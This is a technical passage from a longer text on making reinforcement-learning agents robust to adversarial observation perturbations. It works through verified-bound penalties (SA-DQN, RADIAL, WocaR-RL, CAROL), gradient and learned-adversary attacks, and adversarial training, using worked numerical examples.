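where c is a small positive constant. The expression in square brackets is positive if some allowed observation makes another action overtake a*. Once a* leads by at least c for every allowed observation, the penalty stays at −c and no longer affects training. This is a hinge loss, which is common in classification, and a* plays the part of the correct label.

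The penalty depends on which bound replaces the inner maximum. In the earlier two-action example with ε = 0.1, a linear relaxation proves that action 1 keeps its lead of 0.1. If c = 0.05, the state then contributes nothing to the gradient. Bounding Q1 and Q2 with separate intervals allows Q2 to exceed Q1 by up to 0.3, so the same state gets a penalty of 0.3 even though no allowed perturbation changes its action.

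The label a* is only the network's current choice of action. Early in training this choice is often wrong, and the penalty then makes a bad action more stable. A policy that ignores its observations, like the coin-flipping agent in the three-state example, does not change when they are perturbed, so none of these penalties discourages it. Only the ordinary loss trains the agent to use its observations, so the choice of the penalty weight κ matters. For SA-PPO, Zhang and colleagues tried six weights from 0.003 to 1. For SA-DDPG, they searched from 0.1 to 3 on two small tasks and from 30 to 1,000 on the others.

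### A separate student network

SA-DQN trains a single network toward two goals that can conflict. Its Q-values should match the actions' true returns, and the best action's Q-value should exceed the others by a safe margin. If two actions differ by 0.1 in return, a network with accurate Q-values can make its choice more stable only by becoming less sensitive to the observation, because widening the gap would make the Q-values inaccurate.

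RS-DQN, or robust student DQN, avoids this conflict by using two networks. Fischer, Mirman and Vechev introduced it in 2019, before SA-DQN. A Q-network learns the values of actions, and a student network learns to imitate the Q-network's choices. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the method treats the chosen actions as labels and trains the student with an existing verified-training method for classifiers. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, the advantage of using two networks is that training can constrain the student without much affecting what the Q-network learns.

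The student's output scores only rank the actions and don't have to equal expected returns. Training can therefore widen the gap between two actions' scores until even plain interval bounds certify the choice.

Training a student to imitate the Q-network adds a step that can introduce errors. A student that imitates imperfectly will sometimes choose a worse action even without an attack, and it also inherits the Q-network's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues attribute SA-DQN's better scores in most of the games they tested to learning the agent directly instead of through imitation. They also note that it is unclear how to extend the imitation approach to continuous actions, where there is no short list of labels.

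### Penalising only the changes that matter

SA-DQN treats all rival actions alike. If the top two actions are worth almost the same, a switch between them is harmless, yet the hinge loss still tries to prevent it. RADIAL, the method of Oikarinen and colleagues, weights each possible switch by how much it would cost. Its total loss is

κ × ordinary loss + (1 − κ) × adversarial loss

with κ between 0 and 1, so κ = 1 is standard training. (In this formula a larger κ means less emphasis on robustness, the reverse of its role in Zhang and colleagues' penalties.) The "adversarial loss" involves no attack. Oikarinen and colleagues compute it from interval bounds.

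For a DQN that took action a in state s, the adversarial loss adds up one term for every action y:

Q_diff(y) × max(0, Q_upper(y) − Q_lower(a) + η)

Q_diff(y) is the amount by which Q(s, a) exceeds Q(s, y), or zero if it doesn't. The second factor measures how far the interval for y overlaps the interval for a, plus a safety margin η, which is half of Q_diff(y). During each update the optimizer treats Q_diff as a fixed number, so it cannot lower the loss by giving the actions equal Q-values on the unaltered observation.

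We can compute this for the two-action agent at x = 0.5 and ε = 0.1 after adding a third, clearly worse action with value Q3 = ReLU(2x − 0.9). The agent takes action 1, which has a value of 0.5, a lower bound of 0.3 and an upper bound of 0.7.

| Rival action | Q-value | Interval | Q_diff | Overlap with margin | RADIAL's term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 − 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.35 | 0.035 |
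| 3 | 0.1 | 0 to 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.20 = 0.20 | 0.080 |

Most of RADIAL's loss comes from action 3. Its interval only just touches the lower limit of action 1, but its term is more than twice as large as action 2's because switching to it would lose four times as much value. With the same intervals, SA-DQN's hinge loss would depend only on action 2, which is nearly tied with action 1 and could exceed it by the largest margin.

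(In this example neither switch can really happen. Action 1 stays ahead of both rivals for every x from 0.4 to 0.6, so the whole penalty of 0.115 is a product of loose intervals.)

The margin makes the loss stricter than a certificate. For action 2, the intervals stop overlapping once ε falls below 0.025, but the loss term reaches zero only when ε falls to 0.0125. At ε = 0 all the terms are zero, because the margin is only half the gap between the exact Q-values.

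Oikarinen and colleagues use a DQN with a "dueling" design, which lets them avoid one source of loose bounds. One part of the network estimates the value of the state, and another estimates each action's advantage, meaning how much better or worse the action is than the state's value. The Q-value is the sum of the two. They bound only the advantages, because the state's value is the same for every action and can't affect which action has the highest Q-value. Bounding the state's value as well would widen every interval, and the overlap calculation would then include uncertainty that cancels out when actions are compared.

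They use almost the same loss for A3C, an algorithm whose network outputs a probability for each of a few actions. The difference in probability replaces Q_diff, and the overlap is between the scores the network uses to compute its probabilities.

### A pessimistic version of the PPO loss

With continuous actions there is no list of rivals whose intervals a loss could keep apart. For PPO, Oikarinen and colleagues instead bound the training loss itself. Ordinary PPO looks at an action that the agent took and at its advantage A, an estimate of how much better than average it turned out. It then computes the ratio r between the action's probability density under the new policy and under the old one. The loss for that step is

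−min(rA, clip(r)A)

where clip(r) keeps the ratio close to 1, for example between 0.8 and 1.2. Minimising this loss makes good actions more likely and bad ones less likely, but stops rewarding the change once the ratio has moved far enough.

RADIAL replaces r with the least favourable value the bounds allow. It uses the lowest density the action could have over all allowed observations if A is positive, and the highest if A is negative. The resulting loss is at least as large as the PPO loss under any allowed perturbation of the observation.

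Suppose the policy has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the new and old policies are still identical, the agent took the action 1, and the bounds let the mean lie anywhere from −0.5 to 0.5. If the action was good, with A = 2, the ordinary loss is −2. The worst mean is −0.5, where the action's density is 0.535 times its original value, and RADIAL's loss is −1.07. If the action was bad, with A = −2, the ordinary loss is 2. The worst mean is 0.5, where the density is 1.455 times its original value, and RADIAL's loss is 2.91. Clipping doesn't reduce the loss in either case, so improving the worst case still lowers it.

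RADIAL's loss depends on the direction of a change, whereas SA-PPO penalises movement in any direction. If the bounds allowed the mean to lie only between 0 and 0.5, every possible shift would bring it closer to the good action at 1. RADIAL's loss would then equal the ordinary loss, but SA-PPO would still penalise the shift. However, RADIAL's loss relies on noisy advantage estimates and on the single action that the agent happened to take.

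There is a further gap in RADIAL's reasoning. Its loss considers how an attack changes the agent's actions in states that the agent visits without an attack. A real attacker would also lead the agent into other states. Andam and colleagues make this precise with a new inequality. They show that the expected return lost to the strongest attacker is at most the sum of two terms:

- RADIAL's loss, without the clipping, divided by 1 − γ
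- the average D_TV between the normal and the attacked policy, multiplied by 2γ max|A|/(1 − γ)²

The second term, which SA-PPO penalises, covers the drift into other states. This gives a reason to add SA-PPO's penalty to RADIAL, and in Andam and colleagues' tests the combination raised returns under attack compared with RADIAL alone. The inequality gives no comparable reason to add RADIAL to SA-PPO, because the average D_TV bounds the loss of return on its own.

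### Learning the weight of the penalty

All these methods need somebody to choose how much the penalty counts, usually by training many agents with different weights. Andam and colleagues let the training process adjust the weight. Their approach, RaC (for "robustness as a constraint"), maximises the ordinary return on the condition that an attack may cost at most a fraction η of it. The weight λ rises whenever the estimated loss under attack exceeds this limit and falls when the loss is below it:

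λ ← max(0, λ + step size × (estimated loss − allowed loss))

To estimate the loss, RaC-SA uses the performance-gap bound with the corrected constant, and RaC-Radial uses the two-term inequality. These bounds are very loose, which makes the condition much stricter than it sounds. An agent's discounted return is at most max|R|/(1 − γ), so under RaC-SA the average D_TV must not exceed η(1 − γ)/2, whatever the scale of the rewards. With η = 20% and γ = 0.99, this limit is 0.001. A PPO agent could meet it only if its mean action moved by no more than a fraction of a percent of its standard deviation.

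If the agent can't meet such a condition, λ keeps rising until training ends, and RaC would act more like a schedule that gradually increases the penalty than a limit on lost return. Andam and colleagues also make several changes that weaken the link to the theory. They use the largest reward seen in recent episodes instead of the largest possible one. They drop the terms that account for the difference between the new policy and the one that collected the data, and they rescale the penalty's gradient to match the length of the return's gradient. These changes don't make the training less useful, but meeting the condition during training doesn't prove that the finished agent loses at most 20% under attack.

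Someone still has to choose the fraction η. Of the three values Andam and colleagues tried, 20% gave the most consistent results, and the stricter 10% made RaC-Radial fail on the simulated HalfCheetah robot. Unlike a plain weight, η means the same thing in every task, so a reasonable value for one robot is more likely to suit another.

### Penalising the width of the action interval

Albool and Shoukry (2026), in *BernBRS*, train a PPO agent with an even simpler penalty. Their main subject is a verifier that works backwards from an outcome, such as a robot falling over, to the starting states that lead to it. To get a controller with tight bounds for one of their case studies, they adapted a verified-training method for classifiers. That method relies on class labels, which PPO doesn't have, so they penalise the width of the interval for each component of the action:

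PPO loss + λ × average of (upper limit − lower limit)²

The average runs over the observations in a batch and the six action components of HalfCheetah. The limits come from interval bound propagation. The perturbation budget starts at zero, as in Gowal and colleagues' training of image classifiers. It stays there for the first 10% of training, then rises steadily to 0.05 (in units of each sensor's normal variation) by 60% of the way through. The weight λ rises to 3 over the same period.

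This penalty is close to SA-PPO's. The network's normal action always lies inside the interval, so the squared width is between one and four times the square of the largest shift the interval allows. The main difference is that Albool and Shoukry don't divide by the variance of the policy, so the agent can't reduce the penalty by acting more randomly. Leaving out the variance also suits a controller that runs without randomness, as theirs does after training.

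After a million training steps, the interval extended 0.0455 to either side of its midpoint, on an action scale from −1 to 1. The agent's average return over ten new episodes was 4,339, with a standard deviation of 386, so PPO can evidently still train an agent to run with this term in its loss. But Albool and Shoukry used a single random seed and did not report results for an agent trained without the penalty or for tests under attack. It is therefore unclear how much the penalty increased robustness or reduced return.

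## Training on bounds to raise worst-case return

An agent whose actions barely change under attack can still fail badly if its route passes close to a hazard. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, illustrate this with an agent that has to get home past a bomb. If its observations are not altered, it can get home safely by either of two routes. One passes right beside the bomb, where a slight change of direction is fatal, and the other stays well away from it. Penalising changes in action under attack makes the fatal step harder to induce, but it gives the agent no reason to take the safer route.

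WocaR-RL (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning) uses output bounds to estimate the return an agent would collect under the strongest attack, and trains the policy to raise that estimate.

### Backing up the worst action an attacker could induce

For a deterministic policy, the search for the worst observation becomes a search through a set of actions, A_adv(s), which contains every action the policy would take on some allowed observation of state s. The worst-attack Bellman operator T uses this set to update an estimate Q:

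(TQ)(s, a) = average over s′ of [R(s, a) + γ × min over a′ in A_adv(s′) of Q(s′, a′)]

The agent takes action a without interference, and the attacks begin in the next state s′. There, T uses the worst action an attacker could induce, whereas ordinary Q-learning would use the best action. Liang and colleagues prove that repeated updates converge to the policy's true worst-case values.

Computing A_adv exactly is too hard when the agent uses a neural network, but bounds on the network's outputs give a set that is guaranteed to contain it. For a DQN, this set includes every action whose upper Q-value bound exceeds the lower bounds of all the other actions. For a robot, it is the box between the lower and upper bounds on the mean action. The minimum over a larger set cannot be higher, so the backups converge to a lower bound on the worst-case value.

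Suppose the agent can step beside the bomb or onto open ground, with a reward of 1 either way and γ = 0.9. The table gives the same invented bounds on the network's scores for both places, and invented worst-attack values for the actions the agent could take next.

| Next action | Range of scores | Value beside the bomb | Value on open ground |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight on | 2.0 to 3.0 | 8 | 7 |
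| Left | 1.5 to 2.2 | 6 | 6 |
| Right | 0.9 to 2.1 | −20 | 5 |

The agent normally goes straight on, but the scores for left and right could both exceed 2.0, so the bounds rule out none of the three actions. The worst-case value of stepping beside the bomb is therefore 1 + 0.9 × (−20) = −17, and that of stepping to open ground is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. If the two places have ordinary values of 10 and 9, an ordinary backup gives 10 and 9.1, so the route past the bomb has the higher value. A penalty on unstable actions would be the same in both places because the scores have the same ranges.

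Now suppose training lowers the upper limit for "right" from 2.1 to 1.9 beside the bomb. That action drops out of the set, and the value of stepping there rises to 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, which is better than open ground. So an agent can raise its worst-case return by avoiding dangerous places or by making its actions stable there.

### Two critics and a weighted penalty

WocaR-RL trains a second critic, a network that estimates worst-attack values. The critic's loss is the squared difference between its current estimate and the backup computed above. The backup uses only recorded experience and bounds on the current policy, so WocaR-RL does not need the separate experience used to train a learned adversary.

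The PPO version trains the policy on the ordinary advantage plus κ times the worst-attack value. With κ = 0.5, an action with an advantage of 1 and a worst-attack value of −17 scores 1 − 8.5 = −7.5, so PPO makes it less likely. Liang and colleagues raise κ during training from zero to 0.5 for the simulated Ant robot and to 0.8 for the other three.

The DQN version has three Q-networks. One learns ordinary values and another learns worst-attack values. The third chooses the actions, and its training targets mix the values from the other two. (The printed formula gives the weight κ to the ordinary values. Since κ starts at 0, training would then begin with worst-attack values alone, which contradicts the stated purpose of κ, so the formula probably has the two weights the wrong way round.)

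WocaR-RL also keeps a stability penalty like the one in SA-PPO and SA-DQN, but multiplies it by the importance of the state:

w(s) = max over a of Q(s, a) − min over a of Q(s, a)

In Pong, this weight is high when the ball is close to the agent's paddle and low when every move leads to about the same result. PPO has no ordinary Q-network, so its version of the weight is the state's ordinary value minus the lowest worst-attack value. In the example above, this gives 10 − (−20) = 30 beside the bomb and 9 − 5 = 4 on open ground.

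### Where the proof ends

The proof covers the values that repeated exact backups would reach, but the trained critic is a network fitted to a sample of such backups, so its estimates can be too high or too low. Liang and colleagues argue that a poorly trained attacker makes an agent look more robust than it is, whereas their method computes a lower bound. Their operator does give a lower bound, but the trained critic's estimate is not guaranteed to be one.

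Several of the critic's likely errors make the agent look more robust than it is. With continuous actions, the method uses 50 steps of gradient descent to search for the lowest value in the box, and the search can miss it. The critic is also trained on states that the agent visits without an attack, so it has to extrapolate to the other states that a strong attacker would lead the agent into.

It is also unclear whether the PPO experiments used guaranteed bounds for the action sets. The algorithm listing uses interval bounds for the sets and a gradient search for the stability penalty. The appendix on experimental settings reverses this, with PGD for the policy's bounds and a convex relaxation for the penalty. PGD finds only some of the actions an attacker could induce, and taking the minimum over too few actions gives too high a value.

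For the Walker2d and Ant robots, Liang and colleagues compared the critic's estimates with the return under the strongest attack they had. The two rose together during training, but on different scales because the training program normalises rewards. This supports using the critic to guide training, but its estimates can't be read as guaranteed returns.

### Passing intervals through a learned model

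In *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*, Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri (2023) bound the return by following the attack through the environment step by step. Their method, CAROL, learns a model that predicts the next state and reward, then uses abstract interpretation, a technique for running a program on whole sets of values at once. Each set is a box with a lower and an upper limit for every number in the state.

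At each step, CAROL widens the box of possible states by the perturbation budget to get the possible observations. The policy turns these into a box of actions, and the model turns the states and actions into boxes of next states and rewards. The lowest possible rewards add up to a lower bound on the return in the model.

Yang and colleagues give a small example with a known environment. The state starts at 1, the agent's action equals the number it observes, and the next state is the current state plus the action plus random noise with mean zero. The reward is the state plus the action, and the attacker can shift each observation by up to 0.5. The table shows two steps without the noise.

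| Step | True state | Observation and action | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 1 to 3 | 2.5 to 5.5 |

The total lies between 4 and 8, compared with 6 without an attack. The lower bound of 4 is exact here, because an attacker who subtracts 0.5 at both steps reaches it.

Boxes can be far too loose for an agent that corrects its own errors. Suppose the action is the negative of the observation, so the agent always tries to return to zero. Without noise, the next state is the attacker's last shift with the sign reversed, so it lies between −0.5 and 0.5. But intervals treat the state and the action as independent, so they don't account for the cancellation. The width of the box grows from 0 to 1, 3, 7 and eventually 1,023 after ten steps, although the true width is still 1.

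During training, CAROL simulates short episodes in the model and limits the gap between the unattacked return and the lower bound. It adjusts the penalty weight much as Andam and colleagues later did in RaC, but it computes the gap from whole simulated episodes rather than from a general inequality about changes in the policy.

CAROL trains with intervals and evaluates the finished agent with the tighter CROWN relaxation. Even so, its good certified results are limited to small perturbations and short horizons. Yang and colleagues trained the agents at budgets of 0.05 to 0.075 but computed certificates at 1/255, which is 13 to 19 times smaller. The certified returns were no longer good at 10 steps for Ant and 20 for HalfCheetah, while a full episode in these environments can last 1,000 steps. CAROL's agents still had better certified returns than agents trained with SA-PPO or RADIAL over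 the horizons tested.

The certificate also depends on the quality of the model. The theorem assumes that the environment's noise is Gaussian and has the same distribution in every state and after every action. This would exclude a robot that slips only when it lands hard. It further assumes that, for any state and action, the model's error stays below a limit ε_E with probability at least 1 − δ_E. CAROL widens its boxes by ε_E at every step. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

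worst-case return ≥ R̂ − √(Var/(Nδ)) − (1 − (1 − δ_E)^T) × C

R̂ is the average lower bound over N simulated episodes of T steps, Var is the variance of those lower bounds, and C is a constant. Yang and colleagues used 25 starting states and δ_E = 0.1. With these values, the middle term subtracts about 0.9 standard deviations for 95% confidence, and the last term subtracts 65% of C at 10 steps and 88% at 20. They plot certified performance as R̂ divided by the number of steps, without subtracting either term, so the theorem guarantees a lower return than the plots show.

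Developers can measure the model's error on data they have collected, but an attacker may push the agent into states that are rare in those data. The model may be much less accurate in those states, and the theorem applies only if the error limit holds there too.

### Whether ordinary optimal play is already robust

WocaR-RL and CAROL train agents for worst-case return as well as ordinary return. The two goals coincide under the consistency assumption of Li and colleagues, which rules out perturbations that lead to a state with a different optimal action. But a DQN is already trained to find the ordinary optimal policy, so its severe failure under attack is puzzling.

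Their explanation is that ordinary training keeps the average error of the Q-values small, whereas robustness depends on the largest error. Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, and the right action is always worth 0.2 more than the wrong one. The network is accurate except in 100 evenly spaced intervals, each 0.0001 wide, where it overrates the wrong action by 0.3. Its average error for that action is 0.003, and it chooses wrongly in 1% of states. But an attacker who can shift the observation by 0.005 can move it into one of these intervals from any state, and so can make the agent choose wrongly everywhere. If the largest error in any Q-value were below 0.1, the right action would always have the higher Q-value and this attack would be impossible.

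Li and colleagues prove that there is an environment where a Q-function can make any ordinary average of the errors, including averages of squares or higher powers, arbitrarily small while almost every state still has a perturbation that triggers a wrong action. If the largest error is small instead, the vulnerable states have a total size of only about 2ε. These states lie within ε of the point where the optimal action changes, so they remain vulnerable even as the error goes to zero, and the environment itself violates the consistency assumption.

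The optimal Q-values are unknown in practice, so CAR-DQN works with the Bellman error, the mismatch between a Q-value and the target computed from the next state. It minimises a computable substitute for the largest such error. By a standard inequality, the largest error in the Q-values is at most the largest Bellman error divided by 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, using this inequality to guarantee that every Q-value is within 0.1 of the optimum requires a Bellman error below 0.001 for every state-action pair, and a batch of experience includes only a few of these pairs.

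*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* is about DQNs. A follow-up, *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025), extends the analysis to methods that train a policy directly and again concludes that training should minimise the largest error. Its theory for DQNs also accounts for how the agent samples its experience, but the vulnerable region of size 2ε remains.

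The consistency assumption is less plausible than Li and colleagues suggest. They estimate that the set of states violating it has a size of order ε^d, where d is the number of state dimensions, which would be practically zero for a game frame. But if different actions are best in neighbouring regions, their values tie or jump along the whole boundary, not just at isolated points. In a unit square where "left" is best in one half and "right" in the other, the states within ε of the boundary form a strip of area 2ε. At ε = 0.01, this is 2% of the square, whereas ε² would be 0.01%.

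Size is also a poor guide to how often the agent meets such states. An agent that balances a pole pushes left or right depending on which way the pole leans. The better it balances, the more time it spends near upright, where a tiny perturbation changes the optimal action.

A weaker form of their conclusion can hold without the assumption. Suppose the optimal Q-values change by at most L per unit of distance between states. An action that is optimal in a state within distance ε of the true state is then worth at most 2Lε less than the true state's best action, so the ordinary optimal policy loses at most 2Lε/(1 − γ) under any attack. If Lε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 0.2. Near-ties are therefore fairly harmless when values change smoothly, as they do in much of the pole-balancing case. Beside a bomb, values drop sharply over a short distance, so L is large and the bound is loose.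 The detour favoured by Liang and colleagues can be worth taking there.

### Why WocaR-RL keeps the stability penalty

Experimental results conflict on which part of WocaR-RL makes agents robust. Liang and colleagues removed the stability penalty and still found strong robustness, so they mainly credit the worst-attack critic. Andam and colleagues also trained agents without the penalty, but theirs did badly under attack on all three robots. On HalfCheetah, the lowest return under attack was −89, compared with about 4,400 with the penalty. The two groups used different training settings and attackers, and it isn't clear which difference explains the conflict.

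The penalty probably matters because the optimizer treats the critic's values as fixed numbers when it updates the policy. It can therefore make actions with low worst-attack values less likely, but it gets no direct signal to narrow the bounds that determined those values. In the bomb example, the penalty would have to lower the upper limit for "right" from 2.1 to 1.9. Without the penalty, the sets of inducible actions may stay large, and the critic may then predict disastrous returns from almost every state.

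Andam and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to combine the two, in the form of an inequality like the one they derived for RADIAL. It uses the worst-attack advantage, which is the worst-attack value of an action minus that of the state. (WocaR-RL trains on the values themselves, but subtracting the state's value doesn't change the average gradient.) With α = 2 max|R|/(1 − γ)²,

lost return ≤ −(average worst-attack advantage)/(1 − γ) + 2α × (average D_TV)

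Both averages are over the states the unattacked agent visits, and the advantages are those of its normal actions. The first term is WocaR-RL's loss divided by 1 − γ, and the second is the SA penalty multiplied by a constant.

This inequality adds nothing to the SA bound. By a standard identity, the average worst-attack advantage divided by 1 − γ equals the lost return. The inequality therefore means that the lost return is at most 2α × D_TV minus itself, which simplifies to the SA bound, α × D_TV. The new bound is never tighter than the SA bound. For example, if the lost return is 10 and the SA bound is 30, the new bound is −10 + 60 = 50. Its first term also falls as the lost return rises, so the inequality does not justify minimising that term.

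A second theorem in the same paper better justifies using the worst-attack critic. It bounds the change in worst-case return from one policy to the next, using worst-attack advantages computed for the old policy. The worst-case return rises by at least the new policy's average advantage divided by 1 − γ, minus penalties for changes under attack and for the size of the update. The critic is useful here because it shows which actions would improve on the old policy.

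Andam and colleagues base a training method, RaC-Mono, on this theorem. It requires the lower bound on the improvement to be at least zero and raises the weight λ on this constraint when the bound is negative. At γ = 0.99, the constraint can be met only if an attack changes the action probabilities by at most 0.005 on average. An agent that leaves its policy unchanged violates the constraint if attacks affect its actions at all, even though its worst-case return hasn't fallen.

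RaC-SA and RaC-Radial do not account for how far each update moves the policy. For RaC-SA, Andam and colleagues show that this omission can add 2α times the average D_TV between successive policies to the permitted loss. If this average is 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the addition is 400 max|R|. No policy can collect more than 100 max|R|, so meeting the condition guarantees nothing in this case.

Andam and colleagues also cap the weight λ at a value chosen from 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. An agent that keeps failing its condition eventually reaches the cap and then trains with a constant weight, much as in the older methods. Before that, the gradual rise in λ may serve as a warm-up. Andam and colleagues increase the perturbation budget slowly over the first 75% of training for the older methods, but use no such schedule for the RaC agents.

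## Training on attacked observations

A developer can attack the agent during training instead of bounding the network's outputs. This requires only a way to find harmful observations. The usual tools for finding them come from work on image classifiers.

### Gradient attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes how a loss changes with each entry of the observation, then moves every entry by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. For a DQN, the loss measures how little the Q-values favour the agent's normal action, so raising it pushes the network towards a different choice. PGD takes K smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

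s ← s + (ε/K) × sign(gradient of the loss at s)

No entry can move by more than ε in total, so the result stays within the budget.

With continuous actions, a better target is Q(s, π(ŝ)), the value in the true state s of the action that the policy outputs for the altered observation ŝ. The attack lowers this value by following its gradient back through the critic and the policy network. Zhang and colleagues found that an earlier version of the attack evaluated the critic at the altered observation instead of the true state, and that correcting this made the attack more successful.

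A gradient only describes the network close to the current observation, so these attacks can miss harmful observations further away. For example, if we add 0.05 to Q2 in the earlier two-action agent, then at x = 0.5, Q1 is 0.5 and Q2 is 0.45, so the agent chooses action 1. With ε = 0.3, any observation from 0.2 up to 0.275 makes it choose action 2. But around 0.5 both Q-values rise at the same rate, so the gradient of the loss is zero and neither FGSM nor PGD changes the observation. Starting from a random point in the allowed range helps only if that point is below 0.3, which happens one time in six.

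### Why the simplest procedure fails

In the simplest form of adversarial training, an attack alters the agent's observations at some or all steps, and the agent acts on the altered observations and learns from the resulting episodes with the ordinary learning rule. Zhang and colleagues tried this with PPO on three simulated robots, including the one-legged Hopper. The table shows the trained agents' natural returns.

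| Robot | Ordinary PPO | Half the steps attacked in training | All steps attacked in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 3,168 | 174 | 6 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | −11 | −113 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 234 | 141 |

Training on attacked observations did not make the agents more robust. Under the strongest attack tried, the Hopper agent trained with half its steps attacked had a return of 42, compared with 733 for ordinary PPO. A DQN trained on Pong with half its frames attacked won by only 10 points instead of 21 without an attack, and still lost by 21 under PGD.

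Training on attacked inputs works well for image classifiers. A slightly altered photograph of a dog keeps its correct label, and a wrong answer doesn't affect which image comes next. An agent has no labels and produces its own training data. If an attack makes Hopper fall over at once, the agent learns almost nothing about hopping from that episode. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) warns that the agent may lose the reward signal it needs to improve, or may stay stuck in a poor region of the environment.

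A second problem is that the training attack may minimize the wrong quantity. PPO learns the value V(s) of each state but not the value of each action, so the attack in these experiments searched for the observation ŝ with the lowest V(ŝ). Such an observation represents a bad state to be in, but showing it to the agent does not necessarily make the agent act badly.

For example, suppose a car is 0.1 to the right of the lane's centre, and at each step it corrects half of the offset it observes. The attacker can shift the observation by up to 0.2, so the car may see any offset from −0.1 to 0.3. The attack shows 0.3 because that is the worst of these positions. The car then steers left by 0.15 and ends up 0.05 from the centre, the same distance as without an attack. Showing −0.1 would have been harmful, because the car would have steered right and ended up 0.15 from the centre. The problem is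 worse early in training, when the critic's gradients are close to arbitrary.

It is not clear which of these problems caused the collapse. On Walker2d, the value-guided attack barely lowered an ordinary finished agent's return, so it seems unlikely to have been too strong to learn under, though a half-trained agent may be much more fragile. The collapse is also not inevitable. Zhang and colleagues repeated this kind of training for their 2021 paper, and the median of 21 agents had a natural return of 2,755 on Hopper and 4,058 on Walker2d. They do not explain the difference, but it suggests that the first result depended partly on training settings.

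### Gradient search inside a penalty

Attacks can help training even when the agent acts on true observations and so keeps its ordinary reward signal. The SA penalties described earlier depend on the allowed observation that changes the agent's action most. Training can use a gradient search to look for this observation instead of computing a bound.

For SA-DQN, Zhang and colleagues use PGD. For SA-PPO, an ordinary gradient search can't leave the true observation, so they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise ξ to each step:

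ŝ ← project(ŝ + η × gradient + √(2η/β) × ξ)

Here η is the step size, a larger β means less noise, and "project" moves the result back into the allowed set. The paper prints a minus sign before the gradient, but the search has to increase the penalty. Ten steps were enough in the paper's experiments.

The search gives a lower limit on the true penalty, whereas a relaxation gives an upper limit. In the earlier example, the relaxation allowed the policy's mean to move from 0.2 to 0.35, which gave a penalty of at most 0.045. If a search only finds an observation that moves the mean to 0.28, the resulting penalty is ½ × 0.08²/0.5² = 0.0128, and the true penalty is between 0.0128 and 0.045. Training on the search result may therefore overlook a harmful observation.

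The two versions use the same penalty and learning algorithm, so comparing them shows what the bound adds. For DQNs, it added a lot. Both versions of the Pong agent won by 21 points under a 10-step PGD attack, but Zhang and colleagues could certify every action of the agent trained with bounds and none of the actions of the agent trained with PGD. The bounds on the second agent's network were too loose to prove anything, so the lack of certified actions doesn't mean that the agent was fragile. In the game RoadRunner, training with bounds also raised the return under attack from about 20,400 to 44,700.

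With PPO, agents trained with the search had slightly higher returns than the bound-trained agents under the strongest attack on all three robots, for example 1,403 against 1,224 on Hopper. An agent can therefore gain robustness from an SA penalty without any bounds in training. These figures don't establish that the search is better, because they come from single agents and PPO's results vary a lot between training runs.

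### Training against a learned adversary

A gradient attack chooses a perturbation for its effect on the current action. A stronger attacker would plan ahead, perhaps accepting a harmless step now to cause a fall later. Finding the best attack on a fixed policy means solving an MDP, so a developer can train an attacker with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

Zhang and colleagues do this with PPO. The attacker is a network that receives the true state and outputs a perturbation, which the program clips to the budget. Training the attacker only requires running the agent, not access to its gradients or weights. On the simulated Ant, the strongest earlier attack reduced an ordinary agent's return from 5,687 to 268. The learned attacker reduced it to −872 by making the robot walk backwards.

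Their training method, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), switches between two updates:

1. With the attacker fixed, run the agent on altered observations and update it with PPO.
2. With the agent fixed, run both again and update the attacker with PPO.

The agent's update has to use the altered observations. Zhang and colleagues found that results got worse when the policy and advantage estimates used the true states instead.

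When the attacker is fixed, the agent faces a partially observable MDP, in which the best policy generally needs memory. Zhang and colleagues therefore also trained agents with a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which retains information from earlier steps.

On Ant, memory without ATLA gave a return of −513 under the strongest attack, and ATLA without memory gave 33. Combining them gave 716, and adding an SA penalty, computed with two steps of Langevin search, raised the return to 3,765. The SA penalty alone (SA-PPO) gave 2,511. On this robot, whose state has 111 numbers, making the network less sensitive mattered more than training against a learned attacker. On Hopper, whose state has only 11 numbers, ATLA with memory reached 1,224 and SA-PPO 1,076.

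Alternating training can also cycle, as the three-state example shows. Suppose the attacker shows S2 when the agent is in S1, and S1 when it is in S2 or S3. An agent that learns against this attacker can reverse its behaviour, so that it moves when it sees S2 and stays when it sees S1. It earns the maximum value of 100 under the attack. But if the attacker stops altering observations, an agent that starts in S1 sees S1, stays there and earns nothing. The attacker's best reply is therefore to show S1 truthfully and to show S2 in both other states. The agent's best reply to that is its original policy, and the cycle starts again. The coin-flipping policy is safe against every attacker in this example, but it is not the best reply to any of the attackers in this cycle.

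ATLA makes small updates instead of jumping to the best reply, which may dampen such cycles, but nothing guarantees that it will settle on a robust policy. An agent with memory, trained on Hopper with ATLA and the SA penalty, had a natural return of 3,440 after a fifth of its training, 1,161 after two fifths and 3,013 after three fifths. Its return under one strong attack fell from 3,181 to 2,244 over the last fifth. Ordinary PPO training is noisy too, so these swings don't prove that training was cycling.

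### Choosing an action instead of a perturbation

ATLA's attacker must choose a change for every number in the observation, which is hard to learn when there are many. PA-ATLA, from the paper *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, reduces this burden. As Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, describe it, the learned attacker only picks the action â that it wants the agent to take. A targeted FGSM attack then looks for an allowed observation that brings the agent's action as close as possible to â:

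minimise ‖π(ŝ) − â‖² over ŝ in B(s)

For the Ant robot, the attacker outputs 8 numbers instead of 111. Training alternates between agent and attacker as in ATLA.

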